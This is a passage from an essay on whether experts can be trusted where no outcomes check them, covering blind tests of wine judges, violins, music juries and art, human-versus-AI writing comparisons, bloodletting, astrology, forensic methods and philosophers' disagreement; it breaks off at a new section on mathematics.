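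Kahneman and Klein's view does not settle whether there are moral experts. Their first condition for skill is a regular environment, which they define by the relationship between cues and later events. The wrongness of an action is not a later event, so this condition does not clearly apply to ethics. The evidence for their view also comes from subjects in which researchers could check the answers. Psychologists learned that clinicians predict badly by checking what happened to the patients. Nobody has tested moral advisers in this way, so the claim that they lack skill is an inference from other fields. The inference is reasonable, because moral intuitions presumably come from the same memory and habits of learning as other intuitions, but it is less secure than the finding about clinicians.

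The inference challenges particularists, whose best moral judges may be unable to explain their verdicts. The neonatal nurses could not explain their judgments either, but blood tests provided a check on those judgments, and researchers could then identify the signs the nurses had been using. Someone who claims a similar skill in ethics needs another explanation of how she acquired it.

### Reasoning without feedback

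Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, and people can correct some intuitions by reasoning alone. In one of their examples, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents. About half the students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard gave this answer, as did about 90 percent at some less selective universities. But if the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The ball costs 5 cents, and a student can work this out without anyone marking the answer.

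Some answers are also much easier to recognize than to find. In another test that Kahneman and Klein describe, people look for a word that goes with each of three others, such as "dive", "light" and "rocket". Few people find "sky" quickly, but everyone can see that it is right once they hear it. Driver hopes that a good moral explanation works the same way. But people who speak the same language share the associations that make "sky" correct, while people who disagree about abortion often do not share the moral assumptions that would make an explanation convincing.

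Good reasoning can also fail to produce accurate predictions. Larrick and Feiler give the example of an astrologer who reasons consistently, and perhaps eloquently, about the influence of the stars, although her predictions have no connection with what happens. Einhorn and Hogarth discuss a related proposal to judge decisions by how they were made, because luck affects the results. They see much merit in it, but point out that judging the process requires an adequate understanding of the task. Someone who believes in astrology will think the astrologer reasons well.

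The same distinction applies to moral philosophers. Training may teach them to notice a contradiction or a missing premise, and a client can often confirm such a mistake once they point it out. This does not mean they choose better premises, which often rest on intuitions about cases. Philosophers also do not always use the skills they have. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment, telling them to reflect did not detectably reduce the influence of wording and order on their judgments. The lack of feedback is therefore a stronger reason to doubt an adviser who says only that euthanasia is wrong than one who shows a client that the client's reason for opposing it would also forbid a treatment he accepts. The client can check the second adviser's reasoning, but he still has to decide which opinion to give up.

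## Whether judges of wine, music and art hold up in blind tests

Wine judges and music jurors mostly give verdicts and seldom give arguments that a client could check step by step. But a novice who has no idea which wine is best can still test whether a judge says the same about the same wine twice, whether judges who haven't conferred agree, and whether they keep their opinion when someone changes the label. Psychologists call a judgment *reliable* if repeating it gives the same result, and *valid* if it is correct. Researchers can measure reliability without knowing the correct answers, as they did when they varied the order in which philosophers saw dilemmas.

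### The same wine poured three times

From 2005 to 2008, Robert Hodgson tested 65 to 70 judges a year at the California State Fair's wine competition. Each panel of four tasted a flight of 30 wines that included, unknown to them, three samples from one bottle. In *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition* (2008), Hodgson reported that only about 10 percent of the judges scored all three samples within a single medal group. Another 10 percent sometimes gave one sample a bronze and another a gold.

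For comparison, a judge who drew gold, silver, bronze or no award from a hat, with equal chances, would give all three samples the same result about 6 percent of the time, and would award at least one bronze and one gold about 28 percent of the time. The real judges were therefore probably not guessing, but a shopper would be unwise to read much into the difference between a silver medal and a gold. The judges were also more consistent about wines they disliked than about wines they liked.

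Experience did not guarantee that wine judges scored consistently. *Criteria for Accrediting Expert Wine Judges* proposes testing judges' expertise by whether they give similar scores to identical wines. Few judges at a major competition passed, and many who failed had worked in the wine industry for a long time. This is what one would expect when feedback is poor, since judges rarely find out that they have scored the same wine twice.

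Hodgson (2009) compared medals across 13 American wine competitions. Of 2,440 wines entered in more than three of them, 47 percent won gold in at least one, but 84 percent of those gold winners received no award in at least one other. Winning gold at one competition did not make a wine more likely to win gold at another. Chance alone can produce figures like these. If every competition gave gold to a random 12 percent of its entries, a wine entered in five competitions would have a 47 percent chance of at least one gold (1 − 0.88⁵).

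One competition organizer called the findings "hogwash", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Findings of wine contest study hard for critics to swallow*. A fairer objection is that 30 wines in a row would tire anyone's palate and the same judges might do better over a long dinner, though wines win their medals at competitions.

### Price, colour and reputation

In 2008 Robin Goldstein and colleagues analysed more than 6,000 blind tastings by about 500 people, who did not know the wines' prices. On average, the tasters enjoyed expensive wines slightly less than cheap ones. Tasters with some wine training showed signs of the opposite preference. This suggests that they had learned either to like what the market values or to notice something that other people miss, but blind tasting can't show which.

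Price matters more when people know it. In another experiment from 2008, Hilke Plassmann and colleagues had people taste wine in a brain scanner and told them its price. When the stated price was higher, people said the wine was more pleasant, and a brain area that researchers associate with experienced pleasantness was more active. The tasters may have reported their pleasure accurately, but that pleasure was partly a response to the price.

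In the best-known experiment of this kind, Gil Morrot, Frédéric Brochet and Denis Dubourdieu (2001) asked 54 winemaking students at the University of Bordeaux to describe the smell of a white wine and a red one. At a later session, the students compared the white wine with a glass of the same wine dyed red. They mostly described the dyed wine with the words they had used for the red. The result suggests that what tasters report as a smell depends partly on what they see. It does not prove that experts cannot tell red wine from white, as people often claim, because the tasters were students and colour is normally excellent evidence about what is in a glass.

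*Art perception is affected by negative knowledge about famous and unknown artists* reports a similar effect for paintings. In its experiments, people who had learned something bad about an artist liked the artist's paintings less and also rated their quality lower. The artist's fame made no detectable difference. Hume's ideal critic, who is free from prejudice, would not have let knowledge about the artist affect the quality ratings.

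### Old violins and new ones

Fritz, Curtin and colleagues, in *Preferences among old and new violins*, cite the wine-price experiment and ask whether the price of a Stradivari affects violinists similarly. In 2010 they brought three old and three new violins to a hotel room in Indianapolis during an international competition. Two of the old violins were by Antonio Stradivari and one was by Giuseppe Guarneri "del Gesù". Together the old violins were worth about $10 million, roughly 100 times as much as the new ones. Twenty-one experienced violinists tried the instruments in dim light, wearing welders' goggles, and the researchers dabbed scent under the chinrests to mask any distinctive smell.

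Given 20 minutes with all six violins, 13 of the 21 players chose a new one to take home. The researchers then asked the players where their chosen violins came from. Seven had no idea, seven guessed wrongly and three guessed correctly. Earlier, the players had compared violins in pairs, playing each for a minute, and one pair had come up twice without their knowledge. Only 11 of the 21 made the same choice both times, about as many as expected by chance.

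Later trials were larger. In *Soloist evaluations of six Old Italian and six new violins*, ten renowned soloists each tried the twelve violins in two 75-minute sessions, one in a rehearsal room and one in a concert hall. Six chose a new violin for an imaginary tour, and as a group they could not tell old from new. *Listener evaluations of new and Old Italian violins* (Fritz, Curtin and colleagues, 2017) tested audiences in halls near Paris and in New York, where soloists behind a screen played three new violins and three by Stradivari. The 55 listeners in Paris and the 82 in New York thought the new violins carried better, and the New York audience also preferred their sound. In another part of the Paris experiment, listeners guessed whether each of seven violins was old or new, and 122 of 273 guesses (45 percent) were right.

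These results count against the belief that old Italian violins have a special sound that musicians can recognize, but violinists may still have settled preferences. Saitis, Giordano and colleagues (2012), in *Perceptual evaluation of violins*, asked 20 skilled players to rank eight violins ten times over two sessions several days apart. About half of the correlations between two rankings by the same player were statistically significant. Only 7 percent of those between rankings by different players were significant, and chance alone would produce about 5 percent. The players were more consistent with themselves than with each other, and they had almost no shared taste for a novice to follow.

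One experiment did find a shared preference for a Stradivari. Rozzi, Voltini and Antonacci (2022), in *A listening experiment comparing the timbre of two Stradivari with other violins*, gathered 70 violin makers and violin-making students in a concert hall in Cremona. A violinist behind a curtain played part of a scale on a reference violin and then on one of four others. Fifty-five listeners were more consistent than 95 percent of simulated listeners who answered at random. Of these 55, 43 gave their highest score for pleasantness to one particular Stradivari, and only two gave it to a factory-made violin worth about 300 euros (ties were possible). However, the reference violin was also a Stradivari, and listeners mostly heard little difference between it and a violin from 1917. About half of the listeners were also students at the same school, so they may have agreed because they had learned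 the same taste.

Researchers also disagree about how to run blind tests of violins. *Materials Engineering of Violin Soundboards by Stradivari and Guarneri* objects that in live tests listeners forget one sound before they hear the next, and that nobody makes the violins equally loud. In blind tests with recordings, where listeners could switch back and forth, Stradivari violins did better.

### What juries see and hear

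At the Queen Elisabeth Competition in Brussels, twelve finalists play over six evenings in an order decided by lot. The economists Victor Ginsburgh and Jan van Ours (2003) studied eleven of its piano competitions and found that the order and timing of performances helped predict the ranking. Pianists who played at the start of the week tended to place lower. One possible reason is that the finalists all play a newly written concerto, which the jurors are still getting to know on the first evenings.

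Ginsburgh and van Ours found that a high competition ranking helped a pianist's later career, even when it was due to a lucky place in the order of performance. A jury therefore cannot prove its good judgment by pointing to the careers of its winners, because the ranking itself helped those careers.

In a 2013 study, the psychologist Chia-Jung Tsay showed people six-second clips of the top three finalists in ten music competitions and asked them to pick the winner. Most people expected sound to be the best guide, but both novices and professional musicians did best with silent video, as *When eyes outvote ears* (Vogt, Gutzmann and Kopiez, 2026) recounts. They still did so when Tsay reduced the video to moving outlines. *Sight-over-sound judgments of music performances are replicable effects with limited interpretability* (Mehr, Scannell and Winner, 2018) reports the same pattern with nearly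 the same clips, but not with different ones. Vogt and colleagues' own experiment used longer excerpts from violin semi-finals and matched the music and camera angle within each competition.

| Experiment | Guessing | Sound only | Silent video | Sound and video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsay: three finalists, 185 novices | 33% | 29% | 46% | 35% |
| Tsay: three finalists, 103 professionals | 33% | 26% | 47% | 30% |
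| Mehr and colleagues: nine of Tsay's ten sets of clips, 375 people | 33% | 30% | 39% | 36% |
| Mehr and colleagues: new clips, winner and runner-up, 300 people | 50% | 45% | 51% | 43% |
| Mehr and colleagues: winner and someone eliminated earlier, 150 people | 50% | 68% | 45% | 64% |
| Vogt and colleagues: three violinists, 104 people | 33% | 35% | 51% | 38% |

In these experiments, an answer is correct if it matches the jury's decision. If people can pick the winner from silent video, the jurors may have been influenced by how the musicians moved, or better musicians may move differently. The experiments cannot separate these explanations because there is no measure of who played best apart from the jury's decision.

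When Mehr and colleagues paired winners with musicians eliminated in earlier rounds, people could tell them apart by sound but not by sight. In a pilot test by Saitis and colleagues, violinists could consistently tell student violins from better ones, and Hodgson's judges were most consistent about wines they disliked. It seems that judges can often separate the good from the mediocre but have trouble ranking the best. A 2014 study by Tsay doesn't fit this pattern, perhaps because its six-second clips were too short. People who heard one clip of a top-ten orchestra and one of a regional or university orchestra picked the better-known orchestra only 53 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50.

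### Whether good paintings wear better

If experts' preferences came only from familiarity, they would be no guide to quality. The psychologist James Cutting (2003) showed students lesser-known Impressionist paintings four times as often as famous ones. Afterwards, they preferred the lesser-known paintings more often than other students did. Cutting concluded that repeated exposure helps explain why some works become canonical. This would weaken Hume's test of time, since a famous painting would stay popular partly because people keep seeing it.

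All of Cutting's paintings were good by most critics' standards, so a group of philosophers repeated the experiment with pictures that critics despise. They showed students landscapes by Thomas Kinkade, the popular painter whose admirer featured in Levinson's problem, and by the respected Victorian artist John Everett Millais. More than 100 students saw some paintings once and others four or five times, according to the University of Leeds' *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it*. Meskin, Moore and colleagues (2013) report in *How do you know if ‘bad’ art really is bad?* that students liked Kinkade's paintings less after seeing them repeatedly, but this did not happen with Millais's. They suggest repeated viewing as a rough test of quality, since good art gains from it and bad art loses.

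A test like this would be useful to a novice, who could apply it without trusting any critic. But the experiment compared only two painters, and there is another explanation for its result. *The Influence of Art Expertise and Training on Emotion and Preference Ratings* notes that people get bored with simple images sooner than with complex ones, and a painting can be simple without being bad. Someone also has to say which paintings are bad before the test begins. While planning a follow-up, Meskin and colleagues considered using Armen Eloyan, whose work one critic had described as a flagrancy of taste. They found that his pictures grew on them, concluded that by their own test he was not a bad painter, and dropped him. If researchers remove every disliked painter whose work they come to like, the remaining ones will always confirm the theory.

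### Naming a wine and judging it

Some trained tasters can identify wines blind. To become a Master Sommelier, a candidate must taste six wines in 25 minutes and name the grape, region and vintage of each. Most candidates fail. In 2018 the American branch of the organization that runs the examination cancelled the tasting results of 23 candidates because an examiner had leaked information about the wines. The leak was useful only because the questions had correct answers, which could be checked against the bottles.

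A sommelier's identification of a wine can be checked against the grower's records of which grape was planted and where, which don't depend on any taster's opinion. Like the key in Hume's barrel, these records can confirm what she notices in the wine, but they can't confirm that a wine she recommends is good. A panel of sommeliers can vote on its quality, but their votes are more judgments of the kind being tested.

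Even when experts identify something correctly, they may not be using the skill people admire. Specialists can tell whether a violin is a real Stradivari, but Fritz and colleagues point out that they do it by looking at the instrument and its history, never by playing or listening to it.

Some descriptions have agreed meanings and fall between identification and evaluation. Panels of trained tasters learn what "green pepper" means by smelling reference samples, and chemists can measure the compounds that cause the smell, so a trainer can tell a panellist when she is wrong. But people do not always agree more about such descriptions than about quality. In Cremona, Rozzi and colleagues asked listeners how nasal, bright and open each violin sounded, using terms familiar to local makers. Differences between the violins accounted for 11 percent of the variation in ratings of nasality, 18 percent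 for brightness and 39 percent for openness, but 46 percent for pleasantness. Agreement alone therefore does not separate description from evaluation. They differ because a laboratory might one day show that a violin is not nasal, whereas it is hard to imagine a measurement showing that it is unpleasant to people who enjoy it.

In blind comparisons of human and AI writing, too, researchers can check whether readers identify who wrote each text, but not whether they judge its quality correctly. Brian Porter and Edouard Machery (2024) gave 1,634 people poems by ten well-known poets and imitations by ChatGPT 3.5, already an old model at the time. People correctly identified whether a human or an AI had written a poem 46.6 percent of the time, slightly worse than guessing. In a second experiment, other readers rated the AI poems higher overall, but gave poems lower ratings when they believed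 an AI had written them. Most of the people in these experiments knew little about poetry, and Porter and Machery suggest that they preferred the AI poems because those were easier to understand.

In 2025 Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues compared short passages in the styles of 50 award-winning authors, written either by people from graduate writing programmes or by ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. When the models were given ordinary instructions, expert readers strongly preferred the human passages, while other readers were divided. But after the researchers further trained a version of ChatGPT on each author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI passages too. The experts had apparently noticed something in the first set of passages that other readers missed. Prejudice against AI cannot explain their preference, since they did not know who had written what. But the experiment had no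 test, apart from the experts' own judgment, of whether the feature they noticed makes prose worse.

### Consistent judges who may be wrong

A simple model shows how much reliability can reveal. Suppose a judge chooses between two violins, one of which really is better, and picks the better one with probability *p*. If she judges the same pair again without recognizing it, the probability that she makes the same choice is

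*s* = *p*² + (1 − *p*)².

A researcher can observe *s* but not *p*. Solving the equation gives two answers:

*p* = (1 ± √(2*s* − 1)) / 2.

If a judge repeats her choice 80 percent of the time, she is right either 89 percent or 11 percent of the time, and we can't tell which from her consistency alone. If she always repeats it, she is either always right or always wrong. When her skill varies from pair to pair, her average accuracy must lie between the two values for her level of consistency, so a perfectly consistent judge could have any accuracy from 0 to 100 percent.

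Low reliability is more informative. The 21 violinists repeated their choice 52 percent of the time, and a judge with that rate could be right at most about 61 percent of the time. The true rate is uncertain with so few players, but a judge who really was this inconsistent could not be an expert at the task. This assumes that one violin is better than the other. Fritz and colleagues note that the players may have been inconsistent because the violins were equally good. Researchers can rule this out by including some pairs with a difference that everyone accepts, such as a student violin and a professional one.

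Even if individual judges are unreliable, the majority of a large panel will usually be right, provided that each judge is right a little more often than not and their mistakes are independent. Wine competitions already use panels, but Hodgson's comparison of gold medals suggests that panels of the usual size are still unreliable. Larger panels would reduce random errors, but not a prejudice that all the judges share.

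A better study would test whether listeners with different training agree. Researchers could record many violins at equal loudness and play them to makers from Cremona and to musicians from traditions that have no special regard for Stradivari. The listeners could switch freely between recordings and would hear some violins again weeks later under false names. The researchers would also teach two groups of beginners to listen closely, without telling them which violins anyone admires. If the consistent listeners in every group came to prefer the same violins, neither reputation nor a shared teacher could easily explain it, and a novice would have a good reason to take their advice. If preferences differed by tradition, a novice could still use a critic from the tradition whose music he enjoys, but he would have no reason to think that the critic can tell which violin is best.

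## Whether a community of experts can correct itself without outcomes

About half of the Cremona listeners who heard the Stradivari studied at the same school, so their agreement may only reflect what the school taught. Agreement across a whole profession can have the same weakness. A *self-certifying community* is a body of experts whose standing comes only from other members, who train the newcomers, set the examinations and referee the journals. Engineers license one another too, but if they licensed incompetent people, bridges would fall down. In a field without such outcomes, training, examinations and debate among insiders would have to reveal the mistakes that results reveal elsewhere.

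### How an error outlives its believers

A false belief can last in a community of experts with no outside check, even if everyone is honest. Established members choose their successors, and they tend to think better of candidates who reason as they do. By Goldman's test, the successors' agreement adds little evidence for the belief, because people who disagreed would have been less likely to be chosen, but it still looks like evidence. When the belief leads to a failure, members can usually blame something else, such as a careless practitioner or a patient who came too late.

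A simple model shows how much selection can do on its own. Suppose 60 percent of a field's teachers believe theory A, the rest believe theory B, and their students divide in the same proportions. One teacher, chosen at random, examines each student. She passes 80 percent of those who share her belief and 40 percent of those who don't, and the students who pass become the next teachers. If a share *x* of the teachers believe A, the share in the next round is

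*x*(1 + *x*) / [*x*(1 + *x*) + (1 − *x*)(2 − *x*)].

This formula doesn't depend on whether A is true. Suppose A is false and students must also pass an outside test, which all believers in B pass but half the believers in A fail.

| | Believers in A at the start | After 4 rounds | After 8 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outside test | 60% | 78% | 96% |
| Outside test | 60% | 4% | under 1% |
| Outside test, entrenched error | 90% | 81% | 47% |

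The examiners are equally biased with or without the test. However, an error that starts with 90 percent support takes eight rounds just to lose its majority.

Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, has made a similar argument about science and philosophy. People can judge an idea by new evidence from outside, or by their own sense of whether it is plausible, elegant and consistent with what they already know. Some people are much better than others at this second kind of judgment, or discernment. In the sciences, people with good discernment often work out the answer from hints, then collect increasingly direct evidence until everyone else has to accept it. Geologists who disliked the idea of moving continents eventually had to deal with evidence from the sea floor. Philosophers have no such evidence, so a bad idea can survive indefinitely. Its defenders never become known as bad philosophers,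 and they may rise in the profession and hire others like themselves. Byrnes concludes that, roughly speaking, institutions make steady intellectual progress only where even people without discernment can verify it.

His argument explains why outside evidence helps once people have it. But it assumes that somebody collects the evidence and that the evidence is hard to misread, and for a long time neither was true of bloodletting.

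### Pierre Louis and the lancet

In a work published in 1648, the Flemish physician Jan Baptist Van Helmont challenged his colleagues to divide 200 or 500 poor people with fevers or pleurisy into two groups by lot. He would treat his group without bloodletting, the others would treat theirs as they liked, and they would compare the number of funerals in each group. Brabin (2021), in *The possible effects of iron loss from bloodletting on mortality from pneumonia*, notes that no record shows whether the contest took place. Nearly two centuries later, doctors were still bleeding feverish patients, and in 1833 France imported 42 million leeches for medical use.

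The Paris physician Pierre Louis finally counted how many patients died after bloodletting. He published an analysis of 77 pneumonia patients in 1828 and expanded it into a book in 1835, according to the James Lind Library's *The bloodletting controversy*. Of the 41 patients first bled in the first four days of illness, 44 percent died, compared with 25 percent of the 36 first bled later. Louis called this result "startling and apparently absurd".

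The figures were less decisive than they look. Louis noted that the patients bled early included more people over fifty, and a modern reanalysis found that the difference in death rates fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.07). Early bleeding was also associated with an illness about three days shorter. Above all, doctors had bled all 77 patients, so Louis could compare early bleeding with late bleeding but not with none. He concluded that bleeding had limited value but still recommended it for severe inflammation of an important organ, and later writers on both sides of the dispute cited him.

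Doctors also had ways to explain failure. *An Essay on Clinical Instruction*, a British review from 1836, describes how physicians had reasoned that if the first bleeding did not cure an inflammation, they had not drawn enough blood, so they bled the patient a second, third or fourth time. *Spirit of the Foreign Periodicals* stressed that Louis's own bleedings were small, so an enthusiast for bleeding could blame the dose. In the *Abstract of the Proceedings of the Buffalo Medical Association*, an American physician observed that most patients with uncomplicated pneumonia recovered under any treatment or none, so their recovery was no evidence for bleeding. A colleague agreed with the principle but denied that it applied to "sthenic" pneumonia, in which the inflammation is vigorous.

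Any of these replies might have been correct, but the profession had no agreed way of finding out, which Brabin thinks was a fundamental problem. He later pooled hospital figures, mostly from between 1820 and 1863, in which 19.9 percent of pneumonia patients who were bled died, compared with 12.8 percent of those who were not. Nobody had assigned the treatments at random, and most of the unbled patients came later, when other care may have improved. But doctors could have collected better figures at any time after 1648, since a trial needed only patients, a way to draw lots and a count of the dead. *The 'bloody Moloch'* reports that in 1942 a famous medical textbook still described bloodletting as an appropriate treatment for pneumonia.

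### Astrologers and birth charts

Astrologers also have schools, diplomas and professional societies. Shawn Carlson, then a physics student at Berkeley, asked one of these societies to help him design a fair test of astrology. Its advisers listed about 90 respected astrologers, and 28 agreed to take part. *Double-Blind Test of Astrology* (Carlson, 1983; published in *Nature* in 1985) describes the test. An astrologer received a person's natal chart, which shows the positions of the planets at birth, and three profiles from a standard personality test, and had to pick the profile that belonged to the chart's owner. Guessing would be right a third of the time, and the advisers predicted that astrologers would be right at least half the time.

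The astrologers chose correctly for 40 of 116 charts, or 34 percent, and were no more accurate when they thought the match was close. In another part of the experiment, volunteers tried to pick out the description an astrologer had written of them and did no better than chance. Carlson drew no conclusion from this because the volunteers could not reliably recognize their own personality-test profiles either. Their failure still suggests that a client's opinion of whether a reading fits is poor feedback for anyone who learns from clients.

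The psychologist Ertel (2009) made the main criticism in *Appraisal of Shawn Carlson's Renowned Astrology Tests*. He objected that the three profiles were sometimes very similar and that choosing between two would have been easier. He also objected that one of the astrologers Carlson thanked for advice said Carlson had ignored all of it. When Ertel reanalysed the results, he found that the right profile was the astrologers' first or second choice for 86 charts, compared with about 77 expected by chance (*p* = 0.054). Their ratings of how well each profile fitted were also slightly better than chance (*p* = 0.04). He concluded that Carlson's verdict against astrology was untenable, but that the data did not establish astrology either.

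Ertel is right that a test of this size could have missed a small effect. But the surplus came almost entirely from second choices. The astrologers' first choices were correct 40 times, compared with about 39 expected by chance and at least 58 predicted by the advisers.

A later test, reported in *Can astrologers truly gain insights about people from entire astrological charts?* (Greenberg and Ferretti, 2024), used more information about each person. Six astrologers helped design it by suggesting what to ask the people whose charts would be used. For each of 12 people, 152 astrologers read 50 facts and answers and then chose which of five charts was that person's. They averaged 2.49 correct answers, where guessing would give 2.4, and nobody got more than five. The five who considered themselves world-class experts estimated afterwards that they had averaged 10.2 correct answers, but their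 actual average was 2.2. Astrologers with the most expertise agreed with one another 28 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for random choices. This may be luck, since the top group was so small, but it could also happen if training taught astrologers to agree without making them more accurate.

Astrologers could have run such a test in any century. It requires only birth times and someone to shuffle the charts.

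### Hairs, bite marks and inkblots

For most of the twentieth century, forensic examiners compared hairs under a microscope and told juries whether a hair from a crime scene could have come from the defendant. Their mistakes rarely came to light. A conviction seemed to confirm the testimony that had helped produce it.

DNA testing provided a check independent of the examiners. In 2002 Max Houck and Bruce Budowle of the FBI reported DNA tests on 80 pairs of hairs that examiners had judged similar. In nine pairs, the hairs came from different people. After DNA cleared several men convicted with the help of hair evidence, the FBI reviewed its examiners' old testimony with the Justice Department and two outside legal groups. In 2015 they announced that examiners had made scientifically unsupported statements in 257 (96 percent) of the first 268 trials reviewed in which their testimony had helped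 the prosecution. Most of these statements exaggerated what a match could prove, so the figure does not measure how often the matches were wrong.

Bite-mark analysis had its own certifying board. In a 2015 study by Adam Freeman and Iain Pretty, 39 analysts certified by the board looked at photographs of 100 injuries. They agreed unanimously in only four cases on whether there was enough evidence to say if the injury was a human bite. A 2009 National Research Council report had already criticized the lack of research behind the method, and in 2016 a council of scientists advising President Obama concluded that it fell far short of scientific standards. Bite-mark and hair examiners could have received feedback long before DNA testing. A laboratory could have given them marks from known teeth or hairs from known heads and scored their answers.

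The Rorschach test, in which people say what they see in inkblots, had a more mixed result. Clinicians who used it got feedback from meeting patients but misread it. In 1969 Loren and Jean Chapman asked clinicians which responses they had noticed in homosexual men, whom psychiatry then classified as ill. The clinicians mostly named responses that people readily associate with homosexuality but that research had found to be invalid signs of it. The Chapmans then showed students inkblot responses paired with descriptions of patients so that the two were unrelated, and the students reported seeing the same signs. Clinicians could therefore have found the signs confirmed in their own practice and by colleagues, although the evidence for them was imaginary.

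But some Rorschach scores do work. In 2013 Joni Mihura and colleagues reviewed studies of 65 scores. On average, the scores correlated at 0.27 with outside measures such as diagnoses, but only at 0.08 with what people said about themselves. Scores for disordered thinking and perception did best. In 2015 several critics accepted the scores for disordered thinking, including Howard Garb, who had called for a moratorium on the test in 1999. The insiders had been right about part of their method, but no one could have told which part from their confidence or from the critics' general suspicion.

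### Philosophers who do not converge

Philosophy is a harder case, because nobody knows how to run a blind test of whether consequences alone make an action right. When the Italian school of algebraic geometry turned out to have announced false theorems, mathematicians could go back to the proofs. Philosophers can check whether a conclusion follows from its premises, but they usually disagree about the premises.

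David Bourget and David Chalmers ran the PhilPapers surveys of professional philosophers in 2009 and, more widely, in 2020. Both times, 59 percent thought that free will is compatible with determinism. In 2020, 37 percent accepted or leaned towards virtue ethics, which starts from good character, 32 percent towards theories based on duty, and 31 percent towards theories based on consequences. If only one of these is true, at most 37 percent of philosophers had found it. They agreed more about some other questions. For example, about 80 percent thought that the external world exists and that we can know about it.

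Asking the specialists does not always help. In 2009 about 15 percent of the philosophers surveyed believed in God or leaned that way, compared with about 72 percent of specialists in the philosophy of religion, so a novice who trusts the specialists will reach the opposite conclusion from one who trusts the profession. Perhaps studying the arguments convinces people, or perhaps believers are more likely to study them.

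Ross offers a partial defence in *Are Philosophers Absurd?*, a 2026 paper for the Aristotelian Society. He notes that philosophers, like scientists, divide their work into ever smaller questions, yet are reluctant to take one another's answers on trust. He argues that such trust is reasonable within a research programme, whose members share assumptions and methods. A philosopher who already thinks that only welfare matters can rely on a colleague's work on how to measure it. He also argues that such a group could know the answer to a big question even while the rest of the profession disagreed, provided its methods were reliable, just as someone lucky enough to attend a school that taught science instead of creationism still knows the science.

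This may comfort a philosopher, but a novice needs to find out which programme has the reliable methods. Astrologers also share assumptions and build on one another's work. Ross accepts that, since the programmes contradict each other, most are probably wrong, and any given philosopher probably belongs to a wrong one.

Many philosophy journals reject more than 90 percent of submissions, but this selectivity may not make peer review a reliable check. Levy's *Philosophy, Bullshit, and Peer Review* (2023) discusses a paper by Jason Stanley that three of the four most prestigious journals rejected. The paper grew into a book that, by Stanley's account, became the fifth most cited recent work in those same four journals. Levy does not think this shows that the reviewers were incompetent, because later readers had evidence that the reviewers lacked, including the book's publisher, its author's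 position at Yale and the attention it had received. Levy has not read the book himself but is very confident that it is excellent.

Levy may well be right about the book. Reputation can be good evidence that a work is competent and interesting, which is mostly what reviewers try to judge. It is much weaker evidence that the work's conclusion is true, since philosophers also admire books they disagree with. Levy notes that attention can attract more attention, and that chance helps decide which papers start a debate. He also argues that readers reasonably work harder to make sense of an author they trust. For instance, the Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen dismissed a sentence by Étienne Balibar as impossible to clarify, but Harry Frankfurt paraphrased it easily. Levy suspects that Cohen had lost patience with Balibar's school. If so, insiders may be the least likely to notice mistakes by people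 they admire.

### Progress by elimination

Optimists reply that philosophers make progress by exposing errors and drawing distinctions, so agreement on the big questions is the wrong measure. The standard example is Edmund Gettier's three-page paper from 1963, which challenged the view, held by many philosophers, that knowledge is true belief with a good justification. Suppose a woman looks at a clock that has always been reliable, reads three o'clock and believes it. It is three o'clock, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours ago. Her belief is true and justified, yet most people would say that she doesn't know the time. Distinctions can be just as useful. Two people arguing about a harmful mistake may stop once they separate whether the act was wrong from whether the person deserves blame.

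A novice can follow such examples without trusting anyone, so philosophers can show outsiders at least some of their progress. But even after Gettier, about a quarter of philosophers in the 2020 survey accepted or leaned towards the old definition. Eliminating errors also gives a novice only limited help. If one of ten theories is true and philosophers refute six of the others, a novice choosing at random among the remaining four has a one-in-four chance of being right, up from one in ten. Ross has argued that a community makes progress by asking new questions and gathering evidence, but he now doubts that such progress, which he compares to Sisyphus getting his rock halfway up the hill, is enough if the work can never be finished.

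Philosophers do sometimes largely abandon an idea, so Byrnes exaggerates if he means that philosophical ideas never die. Idealism, which holds that reality is in some sense mental, was a dominant approach well into the 1950s, according to Ross. In 2020 only about 7 percent of philosophers accepted or leaned towards it as a view of the external world. No experiment refuted it, but its opponents may have had better arguments, or they may have trained more of the next generation, as in the model. An outsider can hardly tell which happened, and Wei Dai, who writes about philosophy and AI, has argued that even philosophers do not understand well what makes their methods work.

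### Signs an outsider could have used

Examinations and exclusive journals would not have helped an outsider identify the unsound communities. The dentists who could not agree on what a bite looks like were certified, and Paris had some of the most respected medical schools in Europe. Those schools also taught some treatments that worked. Louis remarked in 1837 that intermittent fevers, which doctors treated with quinine, almost always responded to treatment. A patient who trusted his doctor's diploma would have done well if he had malaria but badly if he had pneumonia.

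Comparing the judgments of experts who cannot confer is useful mainly when they disagree. Someone who knew nothing about teeth or planets could have seen that bite-mark analysts contradicted one another about the same case, and that astrologers did too. High agreement proves less, since physicians agreed about bloodletting for centuries and were wrong. Agreement is stronger evidence when people using a different method reach the same answer, as when a DNA laboratory confirms a hair comparison.

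An outsider can also look at whether practitioners agree to a test they could fail, and what they do afterwards. In facilitated communication, a helper supports the hand of a person who cannot speak while that person appears to type. ABAI's *A Hero of Critical Thinking You've Probably Never Heard Of* (2024) describes how staff at the O.D. Heck centre in New York State, who believed in the method, devised their own double-blind test in the early 1990s. They found that the helpers had been producing all the messages without realizing it. Marian Pitsas, an enthusiastic promoter of the method, was visibly shaken but accepted the result. Carlson's advisers also deserve credit for stating in advance what astrologers should achieve.

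By these signs, philosophy looks much better than astrology in some ways. Philosophers make careers out of criticizing one another, and they publish surveys of their own disagreements. But they do not agree on the big questions, and they have no other way to confirm their answers. A novice therefore has good reason to listen when philosophers of rival schools agree that an argument fails, and much less reason to accept any one school's theory of right and wrong.

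These signs come from cases that people remember because a test eventually exposed a mistake. Historians have less reason to write about a closed profession that turned out to be right, so the cases show that certification can coexist with serious error but not how often it does. Warning signs are also easier to find once one knows the result. A fairer study would list professions that nobody had yet tested, ask outsiders to score each one for these signs, and then test them. But it could include only professions that someone knew how to test, and philosophy might not resemble them.

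## Whether proof can take the place of outcomes in mathematics

Pure mathematicians also have no outcomes to check their work against. A false theorem about infinite sets would not make a bridge fall down. Like philosophers, mathematicians train their own successors and referee one another's papers. Yet they seldom argue for long about whether a theorem is true, and people who can't follow their work still trust them. Byrnes contrasts mathematics with moral philosophy because mathematicians have proofs.

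### Easy steps to a hard conclusion

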